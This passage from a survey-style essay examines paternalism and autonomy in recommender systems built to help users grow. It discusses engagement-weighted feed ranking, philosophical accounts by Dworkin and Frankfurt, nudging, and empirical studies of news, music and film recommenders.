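# Paternalism and autonomy in recommender systems built for user growth

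## What recommenders optimise, and what paternalism and autonomy mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, songs or articles, for a particular user. Examples include the Facebook News Feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News. Most large systems order items chiefly by predicted engagement, which is measured behaviour, such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time, that the platform treats as a signal of value. Some researchers instead want recommenders to help people become who they want to be, for instance by widening their taste in music or deepening their knowledge of politics.

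A recommender built to help users grow needs a standard for what counts as an improvement in a person, and somebody has to set it. If that is anyone other than the user, the system may override what the user would have chosen, which raises the philosophical problem of paternalism. Ordinary feeds already reflect many judgements about what users should see, so this section begins with how recommenders assemble a feed.

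### How a feed is built

In *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), Thorburn, Bengani and Stray reconstructed the standard four-stage design from company blog posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order, because ranking scores each item separately and may put ten posts about the same scandal at the top.

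X (formerly Twitter) follows this plan with some steps in a different order. According to the description of its code that X (2026) released in May, one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches for promising posts from other accounts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A model then uses the user's history to estimate how likely they are to take each of fifteen actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author or reporting it. X checks for spam and violence after ranking the posts.

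The ranking number comes from a formula that some platforms call a value model. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

Score = w(like) × Pr(like) + w(comment) × Pr(comment) + w(share) × Pr(share)

Pr(like) is a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability that this user will like this post if it appears in the feed. Engineers train the model only for accuracy. Records of past behaviour cannot determine the weights, w, which set how many likes a comment is worth. Staff either choose the weights directly or choose an overall target, such as keeping users on the platform, and let an algorithm find the weights that best serve it.

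In an invented example, two posts compete for the top of one person's feed. In one, a nurse explains how to read a drug trial, and the other mocks a politician.

| Post | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Score with all weights at 1 | Score with weights 0.5, 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Jibe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.465 |

With equal weights, the explanation ranks first. If a like counts for 0.5, a comment for 5 and a share for 2, the jibe scores more than twice as high as the explanation. The user, posts and predictions are the same in both columns.

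The uneven weights are real ones that X published on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth forty times a like"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian report, lists them alongside others: 20 for copying a link to the post, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Some readers concluded that a single report must cancel 468 likes, and the developers added a note the next day to correct them. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with a small weight it would barely affect the score. Suppose the model gave the jibe a one-in-500 chance of drawing a report from this viewer, which is unusually high. That would subtract 0.468, leaving the jibe at −0.003 and the explanation on top again. The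 weights also change. A little over three months later, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code, listed a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72.

X also alters the scores after adding them up. Antipov says it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author, lowers the scores of repeated posts by one account, moves some posts by little-known authors up towards fifteenth or sixteenth place, and reorders the list so that neighbouring posts differ. Because of adjustments like these, Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. A group of platform veterans, several of them at Instagram, make the same argument in Lawfare, citing freshness and users' survey answers as further signals. They have an interest in the matter, though X's code supports them on this narrow point. But adjustments that reduce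 engagement now may increase it later. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives this reason for adding variety, because a monotonous feed may hold people for now but spoil the platform for them over time.

There is decent evidence that what people engage with differs from what they care about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 basic values, then scored the posts in each user's algorithmic feed and in the plain feed of accounts the user follows. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. People often reply to what annoys them, and X weights replies heavily. In a separate experiment,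 reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set up feeds by their own values, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement order. That result depends on a language model's labels for the values in each post. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished content that attracts engagement from content an ideal feed would put first.

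When survey answers and clicks conflict, the survey answers are not necessarily right. People may flatter themselves in surveys, and Epstein has warned that feeds ranked by self-declared values could do little more than echo personal taste. Still, anyone who proposes to close the gap has to say which of the two better represents what the user wants.

### Paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives an analysis that fits recommenders fairly well. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by omitting to do it, when:

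1. the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other has not consented;
3. the first party does it only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

A platform that ranks posts purely for advertising revenue may harm its users, but it is not paternalistic, since it does not act for their good. A feed built for users' personal growth is designed to act for their good, which is the paternalist's motive. The word "only" in Dworkin's definition is a difficulty here, as he admits, because a company that sells self-improvement by subscription also has a commercial motive. Consent distinguishes a user who switches on a mode for reading more science from one whose feed changed overnight without notice. A user who never noticed the change has not refused it, but has not consented to it either.

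Dworkin finds interference the trickiest condition. The clear cases are force, lying and withholding information that someone has a right to. Moving a post from third place to three-hundredth doesn't seem to be any of these, because anyone who looks for the post can still find it, though in practice almost nobody will look. Whether demotion interferes with liberty therefore depends a good deal on how easily the user can search, switch to another order or turn the feature off.

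Philosophers divide paternalism in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the division between soft and hard paternalism, which depends on whether the person knows what they are doing. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge who cannot understand a shouted warning. A soft paternalist would stop the walker only to find out whether they know about the damage, then let them cross even if it would kill them. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop the walker anyway. An app that interrupts a viewer at two in the morning to ask whether they want to continue, and then follows their answer, is softly paternalistic, while one that shuts down whatever the viewer wants is an example of hard paternalism.

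The other division, which Dworkin labels weak and strong, is between paternalism about means and paternalism about ends. Paternalism about means interferes when people choose poor routes to their own goals, for example by requiring a seat belt for someone who cares more about safety than convenience but still leaves it off. Paternalism about ends interferes with the goals themselves, for example by requiring a helmet for a motorcyclist who sincerely prefers the wind in their hair. Suppose a recommender's user has said they want to learn Spanish but keeps opening celebrity clips. Demoting the clips to help the user learn is paternalism about means, if it is paternalism at all. Demoting them because the system's designers think celebrity gossip is beneath anyone is paternalism about ends.

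Growth is hard to place on either side of this distinction, because growing partly means acquiring new ends. A recommender that leads a pop listener to opera serves an existing end if the listener wanted broader tastes, but otherwise the new end did not come from what the listener already wanted.

The standard objection to paternalism comes from Mill, who argued that a way of living has something in its favour if it is a person's own, whether or not it is the best available. On a view like this, respect for someone's choices is part of their good, and cannot simply be traded against the benefits of overriding those choices. Those who accept some paternalism reply that the benefits can outweigh the harm, or that a small restriction now may protect a person's autonomy later. Others defend only interference that everyone would accept if suitably informed and motivated.

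### Autonomy

A person is autonomous when they govern their life by desires and reasons they can recognise as their own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) distinguish the capacity to do this from the right to have others respect that capacity. A website designed to mislead its visitors violates the right even if experienced visitors notice the deception and their capacity is unaffected.

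The best-known account of the capacity is Harry Frankfurt's, from 1971. People have desires, and they also have second-order desires about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug while wanting to resist the craving, and so acts on a desire they do not accept as their own. The willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Frankfurt's test is whether the two levels of desire agree, however foolish the desire itself may be.

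Suppose two people watch the same short videos until one in the morning, one enjoying the evening and the other wishing they did not want to watch. Their viewing records are identical, so a formula based on those records will treat them identically. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) makes roughly this complaint, applying Frankfurt's and Dworkin's work to argue that recommenders may bypass the question of what users "want to want". The charge is a little overstated, since a "not interested" button gives the unwilling viewer some way to object, though a viewer who would press it at noon may well not press it at one in the morning. Researchers have also tried asking people for their ideal preferences, meaning what they would like to be drawn to, and recommending from the answers.

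A well-known gap in Frankfurt's account is that it covers whether a person's desires fit together but not how they formed. If a recommender shifted someone's second-order desires along with their tastes, those desires could fit together perfectly even though someone else had shaped them. Other philosophers therefore look at a desire's history. Bonicalzi and colleagues place John Christman and Alfred Mele among those who combine the two approaches, requiring both endorsement and the ability to step back from one's motives and revise them. Christman's test is whether the person would have resisted the desire had they attended to how it developed.

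It is hard to draw a non-arbitrary line between histories that disqualify a desire and histories that don't. Parents, teachers and advertisements all shape what people want, and nobody picks their first desires, so a test that required desires to be free of influence would rule out everyone's. A friend who lends someone records for ten years may change that person's taste as thoroughly as any algorithm. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue from cognitive science that the self is far more open to outside influence than everyday talk of autonomy assumes.

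Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, makes a sweeping case against recommenders. Varshney takes autonomy to need both liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences, and agency, meaning the capacity for intentional action. Varshney argues that recommenders evidently take away users' liberty, and often their agency, because users face take-it-or-leave-it terms and rarely give informed consent. The point about consent is a good one, but to show a loss of liberty Varshney would also have to show that the influence is controlling, since a librarian's display table influences what people read too. Bonicalzi and colleagues allow that filtering out irrelevant options can help people with limited time and attention choose in line with their own goals.

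Varshney's more practical suggestion is to measure autonomy with an existing psychological questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It scores how far people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience and how well they resist control. Varshney proposes that the average score across many users could be used to grade a recommender, but does not test the idea.

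### Steering without forbidding

In the 2000s, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued for libertarian paternalism, the view that one can steer people for their own good and still leave them free. It relies on nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that predictably alter choices without removing any option. For example, a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and cake lower down, or an employer enrols new staff in the pension plan but lets them leave. The approach is libertarian because every option stays open without becoming much harder or more expensive to choose, and paternalistic because it aims to make people better off, "as judged by themselves".

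Dworkin doubts that "libertarian paternalism" is really paternalism. A warning label doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty, and as Thaler and Sunstein use the word "paternalism", it could be replaced by "benevolence" with little change in meaning. Some rankings are nudges in this mild sense, but others stretch the definition of a nudge, because a post that never makes the 500 candidates is effectively unavailable to anyone who relies on the feed.

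The test is attractive, but it doesn't specify when people should judge or in what state of mind. An employee may resent the pension deduction at thirty and be thankful for it at sixty-five. Riccardo Rebonato's definition of libertarian paternalism refers to the choices a person would make under idealised conditions, which is different again from asking them today. This vagueness hardly matters in the cafeteria if the diners already want to eat better, but it matters a great deal for growth, because the intervention changes the person judging it. If a recommender turns a football fan into a devoted reader of poetry, they may be delighted with a change that would have appalled them beforehand.

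Thaler and Sunstein also argue that any arrangement of options makes some choices more likely than others, so whoever decides the arrangement influences people. Since some steering is unavoidable, they say, it may as well be towards what is good for people. The argument applies almost unchanged to feeds, because no ranking is neutral. Setting every weight to 1 was itself a decision, and it put the nurse's explanation above the jibe. Newest-first order favours accounts that post often, and random order gives rubbish the same chance as everything else.

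The last step does not follow, because the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify deliberate influence. Passengers on a crowded train, for example, cannot avoid jostling one another, but that does not make it acceptable to shove.

Dworkin asks whether the aim matters if the effect is the same, comparing two cafeterias with identical layouts, one arranged at random and the other on purpose. For a single shelf on a single day, the diners in the random cafeteria are perhaps no more autonomous. But a recommender places items, records the response and places them again, thousands of times and separately for each person. Random placement might push a diner towards fruit on Monday and cake on Tuesday, while a system with a target keeps pushing the same way and learns what works on each person, so its influence can accumulate.

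A defender of steering can fairly answer that a platform that declines to aim for people's good still pursues whatever aim is already built into its weights, which on most platforms is largely engagement. The platform therefore cannot excuse its feed by saying it merely gives people what they want. This leaves open which aim should replace the current one and who may choose it. Dworkin mentions one limited test, under which a nudge restricts autonomy if the person, on learning of it, would reject the influence and it would then stop working. There are several rival accounts of when steering amounts to manipulation, which is a separate dispute.

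### What growth is, and who might judge it

Satisfaction is being pleased with what one gets, given one's current tastes, and a platform can ask about it in a survey. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, including their health, mood and relationships. Considered growth is a change in a person's tastes, knowledge or character that the person endorses on reflection. The three often occur together, but none guarantees the others. A listener can be satisfied by the same forty songs for ten years without growing. Learning the violin is growth for those who want it, but most evenings of the first year are not satisfying. Someone whose phone locks at eleven may sleep better without changing as a person. Reading seriously about a famine may make a person sadder, even if they become wiser and are glad they did it.

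Self-determination theory, the branch of psychology Varshney draws on, holds that wellbeing depends on meeting people's needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others, and that autonomy matters most. If that is right, a system that overrules people to improve their lives undoes some of the benefit by reducing their autonomy.

Growth is also harder to score than satisfaction. Present tastes supply a fixed measure of satisfaction, whereas growth changes the tastes that would do the measuring. So a recommender for growth needs a reference point: the standard by which a change in a user counts as improvement, which means settling whose judgement counts, at what time and under what conditions. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, draws a useful line between standards internal to a person's own point of view, among which Ben-Moshe includes the "true" or "ideal" self, and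 standards wholly outside it. The candidates, starting with those closest to the user, are:

- the past self: what the user wanted before the recommender began to influence them;
- the present self: what the user wants now, going by their choices or their answers;
- the ideal self: what the user would like to want, or would want after proper reflection;
- the future self: what the user will think of the change once it has happened;
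- the designer: what the people who build the system believe is good for its users;
- the expert: what someone with recognised knowledge, such as a music teacher or a doctor, believes is good for them;
- the state: what a law or a public authority lays down for everyone.

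## News and music recommenders built for self-development

*Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (Rodriguez and Watkins, 2009), an early proposal for recommenders that improve people, left those people very little to decide. It proposed that the software that sells books and films should evolve into "eudaemonic systems", which would help people flourish. The name comes from eudaemonia, the ancient ethical theory that the highest goal is well-being, reached by living according to one's values. Rodriguez and Watkins argued that the work people take up, the friends they make and the books they read shape their character. Recommenders already influence these choices, and therefore moral development, so in their view designers should exert that influence deliberately. Thaler and Sunstein move from unavoidable influence to deliberate influence in much the same way, and the objection to their argument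 applies here too.

A film recommender has data only on films, so it cannot suggest a career, or even a novel. Rodriguez and Watkins proposed joining public data sets, 89 of which were already linked and held about 4.5 billion recorded relationships, and adding records of how each person's well-being rose and fell. An algorithm would use this data to compute the best future for each person. In the most ambitious version, it would act before the person felt any need and steer them to options whose purpose they did not see, and they would "take on faith that the algorithm knows what is best".

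This is hard to reconcile with Rodriguez and Watkins's own view that people flourish by actively meeting their needs, since someone whose needs vanish before they notice them has little left to do. Rodriguez and Watkins also don't explain what should happen when a person disagrees with the computed path, or who chooses the measure of well-being. They list measures such as life expectancy, education and freedom for whole societies, but leave the measure for an individual open.

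### Asking the user

Two papers at a 2016 conference on recommender systems proposed returning part of the judging to users. In one, *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization*, Knijnenburg, Sivakumar and Wilkinson proposed that recommenders should mainly help people develop, explore and understand their own preferences. Self-actualization is the psychologist Abraham Maslow's term for fulfilling one's potential. The proposal responded to the fear of a "filter bubble", in which a system narrows what people come across by continuing to serve their existing tastes. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the research on whether recommenders reinforce tastes as mixed and inconclusive. But the proposal doesn't depend on this effect, since a recommender that doesn't narrow people's tastes may still do nothing to help them understand those tastes.

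An ordinary recommender shows a "top-N" list, the handful of items with the highest predicted ratings. Knijnenburg's group proposed adding four other lists: items the system predicts the user will hate, items whose ratings it can't predict confidently, items so little known that the user would be among the first to try them, and items that divide opinion. Their follow-up, *Beyond the top-N* (2018), gives two reasons for such lists: the system gains a fuller picture of the user, and users learn more about themselves.

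Suppose a film service predicts that a viewer would give a heist film 4.6 stars and a slow documentary about monks 1.5. The top-N list will never include the documentary, so if the prediction is wrong, nobody finds out. A list of films the viewer will probably hate could include it. The viewer may then watch it and correct the system, or give up after ten minutes with a clearer idea of what bores them. If half of similar viewers love a film and half detest it, the viewer has to work out which half they belong to, and perhaps why.

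This is a mild form of steering, because the designers choose which kinds of surprise to offer but not where the viewer should end up, and honest labels on the lists let the viewer see why each film is there. The drawback is that part of the screen is filled with films the system predicts the viewer will dislike. *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization*, by the same group, sets out a plan to test the approach and adds complacency to the criticisms of ordinary personalisation.

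In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) objected to treating behaviour as conclusive evidence of what people want. They took an example from Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's main measure was whether people watched, which cannot distinguish a viewer who benefits from the service from one who is addicted to it.

When a user says one thing and does another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities:

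- The user does not understand their true desires. The system should then ignore what they say and go by what they do.
- The user is dissatisfied with what they do and may wish to change it. Recommendations drawn from past behaviour will then strengthen the very habit they want to lose.

A subscriber who asks for documentaries but watches baking contests might be mistaken about their taste or unhappy with what they watch. These two readings call for opposite recommendations, and the viewing record fits both. More viewing data won't settle which is right, but asking about the subscriber's second-order desires might. Ekstrand and Willemsen don't discuss a third possibility, that the subscriber wants documentaries on Sunday and baking contests on weeknights and has no conflict.

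They do not want to discard behavioural data, which is plentiful and predicts later behaviour well. They quote a colleague with experience at Netflix who says it beats explicit ratings "almost always". But they focus on exceptions such as eating better, cutting energy use or changing one's taste in music, where the user hopes to leave past behaviour behind. They suggest letting users give input when designers plan a system, when the system selects an algorithm, while it is running and when researchers evaluate it. They also concede that people may not know what they want until somebody shows them an idea to react to. Others have since recommended articles based on readers' stated ideal preferences, and some feeds now accept instructions that users write themselves.

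Later researchers have adopted the term self-actualization but have not agreed on how to detect it. Guesmi and colleagues (2023) treated it partly as self-understanding. They added interactive visualizations of the system's model of a user's interests to a recommender of scientific papers, then studied whether seeing and exploring the model might help people develop. The study of LuckyFind, a recommender of surprising health news, measured curiosity and satisfaction. More than half of the users changed their preferences, but that figure reveals little about growth because it includes people who reinforced an existing interest as well as those who found a new one or dropped an old one. Other studies measure how far someone has moved from their old tastes. This distance is easy to compute, but a person may regret a large change, and none of these measures tests whether the person endorses the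 change on reflection, as considered growth requires.

### Behaviours in order of difficulty

Ekstrand and Willemsen describe a recommender by Starke and colleagues that orders energy-saving behaviours on a Rasch scale, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for school tests. In a test, the scale measures a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty in the same units. The recommender replaces pupils with households and questions with behaviours. Turning off the lights when leaving a room ranks as easy, and buying an efficient washing machine ranks as hard.

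The model gives the probability that a person with ability *a* carries out a behaviour of difficulty *d*:

Pr(does it) = e^(a − d) / (1 + e^(a − d))

The probability that a user performs a behaviour depends only on the gap between the user's ability and the behaviour's difficulty. For a user of ability 1 and a behaviour of difficulty 2, the gap is −1, so the probability is e^(−1) / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.37 / 1.37 = 0.27. The same user has an even chance of doing something of difficulty 1, because the gap is zero. If the user's ability later rises to 2, every probability goes up.

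| Difficulty of behaviour | Probability at ability 1 | Probability at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A recommender that copied the user's habits would keep suggesting the behaviour of difficulty 0, which this user very likely does already. The Rasch scale lets a recommender suggest something slightly harder, and then something harder again as the user's ability rises. Matching suggestions to ability is also useful outside energy. In an interview for *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), a knitter whose Instagram feed showed work far beyond her level said, "You start to feel disempowered." But the formula does not determine how large a stretch is best, so somebody has to decide whether to aim for behaviours with a 50% chance of success or a 27% chance.

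Somebody also has to decide that harder behaviours are better, because the formula does not. Analysts estimate a behaviour's difficulty from how few people manage it, without considering how much energy it saves. Unplugging a phone charger after every use may well be rarer than turning the heating down by a degree, but it saves far less. The ordering also assumes that roughly the same things are hard for everybody, although a tenant may find it easy to turn down the heating and impossible to insulate the roof.

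The standard in this recommender therefore comes from several sources. Its designers chose the behaviours and the dimension along which they vary, other households' habits fixed the order, and the user may have supplied the wish to save energy. Ekstrand and Willemsen write that the scale can represent goals "the user might wish to attain", so much depends on whether the user does have that wish. For someone who signed up to cut their bills, a push towards the next behaviour is at most paternalism about means. The designers can also check the ordering against an electricity meter and drop behaviours that save almost nothing.

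Growth in musical taste can't be measured directly, as electricity use can. A Rasch scale fitted to listening records would rate music as difficult if few people listened to it, whether it was late Beethoven or a forgotten jingle. A system that treated moving up the scale as growth would therefore reward people for listening to obscure music. For culture and news, designers have mostly had to ask people to state a goal or choose one from a list.

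### A newspaper's two goals

*Reading News with a Purpose* (Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for readers to see the profile that a news recommender builds of them and use it for self-development. The researchers designed it with FD Mediagroep, which publishes the Dutch financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Readers would first see their own data, then how their reading compared with other people's. The researchers warn that this comparison may draw people towards the average. Finally, readers would pick a goal and receive recommendations to suit it.

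The researchers and the publisher identified two goals that fitted the publisher's values. "Broaden Horizons" meant taking small steps away from one's usual reading, and "Discover the Unexplored" meant reading something entirely new. Sullivan and colleagues then tested whether the stated goal affected what people intended to read.

Their 58 respondents were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, not readers of the newspaper. The researchers took reading records for 100 of the newspaper's users in November 2018, picked four very different profiles and turned each into a word cloud, translated and adapted for Americans. Each respondent chose the cloud closest to their own interests and saw a diagram of that profile, which arranged topics by familiarity and joined similar ones with lines. Respondents then received both goals in random order and named three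 topics to explore for each.

The researchers scored the chosen topics on familiarity and similarity. Familiarity depended on how many of the newspaper's articles on a topic the profile's owner had read. Similarity compared the language of articles on the topic with that of articles on topics the owner already followed. Respondents chose significantly more familiar topics under Broaden Horizons than under Discover the Unexplored. Under Discover the Unexplored, they also chose topics that were less familiar than the ones they passed over, but under Broaden Horizons there was no such difference. Similarity had no significant effect in any comparison.

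The significant effects are small. Average familiarity was 1.01 under one goal and 1.00 under the other. The study defines familiarity as a share of published articles, which cannot exceed 1, so the scores must be on some other scale, and it is hard to tell how much a gap of 0.01 matters. It is also unsurprising that people who had just been told to explore unexplored topics picked unfamiliar ones from a diagram that marked them. Sullivan and colleagues point out that respondents were working from a stranger's profile, so some may have been broadening their own horizons instead of the stranger's. Respondents reported what they intended to read but did not read any articles, so the study supports little more than the claim that a stated goal can shift which topics people say they will read about.

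The design gives readers direct control over which goal they pursue, but in the experiment everyone received both goals, so no one chose. Even in a finished product, readers would be choosing between two goals that both involve reading a wider range of the publisher's articles. Neither goal is to follow one subject in depth, check the news once a day or learn enough economics to dispute the editorials. The wording was also partly persuasive, since it told respondents that exploring new topics "can promote creativity and objectivity".

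Choosing from a menu gives users less say than it appears to, because whoever wrote the menu had already decided which kinds of growth to offer. Letting readers write their own goal would have reduced this concern. The menu isn't sinister, since many readers would be glad of either goal and a publisher is entitled to a view about what good reading looks like.

### Six weeks of unfamiliar music

Willemsen, who co-wrote *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, worked with Liang to study how recommenders can help listeners explore music genres they choose themselves. In an early paper, *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration*, they asked people to select a genre they wanted to get to know and compared three methods of recommending songs from it, one of which simply offered the genre's most representative tracks.

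They then tested nudges in a single-session study. Listeners tended to choose genres near their existing taste, but chose more distant ones when those came first in the list. This nudge had less effect on listeners with more musical experience. A slider let people mix songs typical of the genre with songs from the genre that resembled what they already liked, and its starting position influenced where they left it. A single session cannot show whether anybody's taste changed, and participants rated the playlists before spending much time with them.

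So in February and March 2022 the pair ran a longer study, which Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, describe in detail. They recruited active Spotify users, paid them £1 a session and held four sessions over six weeks. In the first, each participant chose one of 13 genres to explore, from a list with the most distant at the top. The tool then produced a playlist by scoring every song in the genre:

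Score = w × (match with the listener's taste) + (1 − w) × (match with the typical sound of the genre)

It measured both matches by four audio properties: energy, positivity, danceability and how acoustic the song was. The experiment varied the starting value of *w*. Some participants received a first playlist with *w* at 0.2, close to what is typical of the genre, and others received one with *w* at 0.8, close to their own taste. From the second session, they could move the slider themselves. Some also saw a marker at their previous setting, to test whether it anchored their choice. After each session, participants saved the playlist to Spotify and were supposed to listen to it until the next session.

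After removing people who failed an attention check, Liang and Willemsen had 338 participants who completed at least two sessions and 251 who completed all four. The default affected choices in the second session, when people who had started with the genre-typical playlist set the slider about 0.08 lower than the others. The two defaults had been 0.6 apart, so only around an eighth of the difference remained after a week of listening and a free choice. The effect then faded. People tried various positions and settled on average near 0.6, whichever playlist they had started with, and the marker for earlier positions did not stop them from trying others.

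The fading of the nudge's effect is reassuring for autonomy, because participants had a visible control, knew what it did and used it to undo the nudge. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants defaults to bring about lasting growth. A second nudge, the order of the genre list, was harder to undo. The list put distant genres first for everybody, and each participant kept the chosen genre for the full six weeks. The average choice was sixth in the list, while a random pick from 13 would average seventh. The order may have had more influence than this small difference suggests, because people in the earlier study leaned towards nearby genres, which were at the bottom of this list. But everyone saw the same order, so this study cannot show how much it mattered.

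It is harder to say whether tastes changed. According to Liang and Willemsen, participants' most-played Spotify tracks shifted "somewhat closer" to the chosen genre over the six weeks. But participants were told to play the study's playlists on Spotify, which could account for some of the shift. Everyone used the tool, so there was no control group, and the least engaged participants were not invited to the last two sessions. Enthusiasm also declined, with 86% of participants reporting that they played the first playlist at least twice, but only 55% the third. A change that outlasted the study by six months would be much better evidence of a new taste. Long follow-ups are rare in this field, and even Starke's group checked on people's energy saving only once, four weeks after giving advice.

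When listeners chose a genre far from their own taste, a playlist typical of the genre satisfied them more than one personalised to their existing taste. Participants also found the tool more helpful when they had explored further. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery* takes up the opposite idea, that listeners should approach a new genre gradually, and *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) proposes short introductions to songs to broaden taste. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) suggests that varied recommendations of electronic music, which was unfamiliar to its participants, may make people more willing to explore, though the support cited for this includes a thank-you message from one participant.

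### Does growth require choosing for oneself?

Liang and Willemsen's listeners used a slider to control their recommendations, but most people using a recommender take what it offers. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo ask how this affects people's knowledge of their own taste.

In their model, a film has features, such as its genre, its length or a surprise ending, and a person's enjoyment depends on how much weight they give to each:

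Enjoyment = θ₁A₁ + θ₂A₂ + … + chance

A₁ is the amount of the first feature in the film, and θ₁ is the weight this person gives it. People are unsure of their weights at first and revise them after every film by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If someone unexpectedly enjoys a film with subtitles, their estimated weight for subtitles goes up. Some features are visible beforehand, but others, like the ending, can't be known until they watch the film. A recommender can infer something about these hidden features from the ratings of people who have already seen the film, so it has an advantage even over a user who knows their own taste perfectly.

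Rafieian and Zuo measure a user's losses as regret, the enjoyment of the best available film minus that of the film chosen, added up over time. Let *g* be the average loss per film from choosing on visible features alone. After *T* films, someone who chooses for themselves has lost at least *gT*. Someone who always follows the recommender has lost at most

√(2σ²rHT)

where σ² measures the role of chance in ratings, *r* is the number of underlying dimensions of taste and *H* is the recommender's initial uncertainty. The first quantity grows in proportion to *T* and the second only with its square root, so following the recommender must eventually win.

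The guarantee that following the recommender eventually loses less than choosing alone can take years to apply. With the paper's values for films (σ = 0.5 and *r* = 40), a catalogue of 3,706 films and a recommender that starts with no idea of the user's taste, the upper limit on the follower's loss is about 12.8 × √T stars over T films. If *g* is half a star, a person choosing alone loses at least 50 stars over 100 films, while the follower's limit is 128, so the formula doesn't guarantee that following is better. Over 1,000 films, the person choosing alone loses at least 500 stars and the follower at most about 405. The guarantee begins at around 660 films, which would take more than four years at three a week.

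To see what happens sooner, Rafieian and Zuo ran simulations on MovieLens, a public collection of a million film ratings. They took 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and held back 20 of each person's films as a test. One simulated user chose films alone, and another always followed a recommender trained on thousands of other people's ratings. The recommender soon picked better films from the test set than even a user with full knowledge of their own weights could. People with moderately unusual tastes gained most, because average ratings already worked well for mainstream viewers and other people's ratings did little to help viewers with very unusual tastes.

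Users who followed the recommender learned less about their own taste. Rafieian and Zuo estimated the regret these users would have felt if the recommender had been unavailable for a single choice, and it was consistently higher than the regret of users who had always chosen for themselves. When the simulation switched the recommender off at random 30% of the time, users knew their own taste about as well as the independent users did and gave up little enjoyment.

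The model does not show that growth requires choosing for oneself. Both kinds of user learn by the same rule from whatever they watch, and only the sequence of films differs. The obedient user is held back by a narrow run of films, and users could learn just as much from a recommender that deliberately varied its suggestions. Knijnenburg's lists of films a user is predicted to hate and films with no confident prediction would be one way to supply the variety. The model also covers only the self-knowledge part of growth, because it assumes that true tastes never change. Its users can discover that they like subtitled films but cannot come to like them.

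Other evidence on taking an active part is suggestive at best. Hutmacher and Appel (2022) reviewed studies of news feeds, music streaming and online dating in *The Psychology of Personalization*. They concluded that personalisation can relieve people of too many options but may endanger well-being if it is opaque and gives them no active role. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when language-model agents help make them. This is a reason to be wary of delegating choices, though the harm is again a loss of variety.

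In Moribe and Ushiama's *Beyond Serendipity* (2026), fourteen people swapped song recommendations with an AI "peer" in a chat and built a playlist of songs that both sides had approved. Each person tried a peer with tastes near their own, a peer with distant tastes and a plain assistant with no set tastes. Their average ratings of how far the session had expanded their interests were 5.21 for the near peer, 4.64 for the distant peer and 4.43 for the assistant. Only the near peer's lead over the assistant was statistically significant, and only narrowly. Some participants much preferred the distant peer, and several complained that the assistant accepted whatever they suggested. Participants recommended songs in all three versions, so the experiment tests whether a partner with opinions helps, but not whether making recommendations does.

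Whether people can grow through choices made for them seems to depend on what is growing. Many people love an instrument their parents chose, so a taste can grow without the person having picked it. Skill in choosing, however, seems to require practice, and Rafieian and Zuo leave the learning of skills to later research. Considered growth needs the person's endorsement, which a listener could give after six weeks of someone else's playlists, provided they had noticed what the playlists were for.

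Rafieian and Zuo offer switching the recommender off as a remedy both to platforms and to users who want to regulate themselves. This again raises the question of who has the authority to decide. A viewer who turns recommendations off on some evenings to keep their judgement in practice is exercising autonomy. If a platform did the same to every viewer without asking, for the sake of their self-knowledge, it would be withholding, for their own good, help they wanted. By Dworkin's definition, that comes very close to paternalism.

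## An experiment that recommended what people ideally wanted to read

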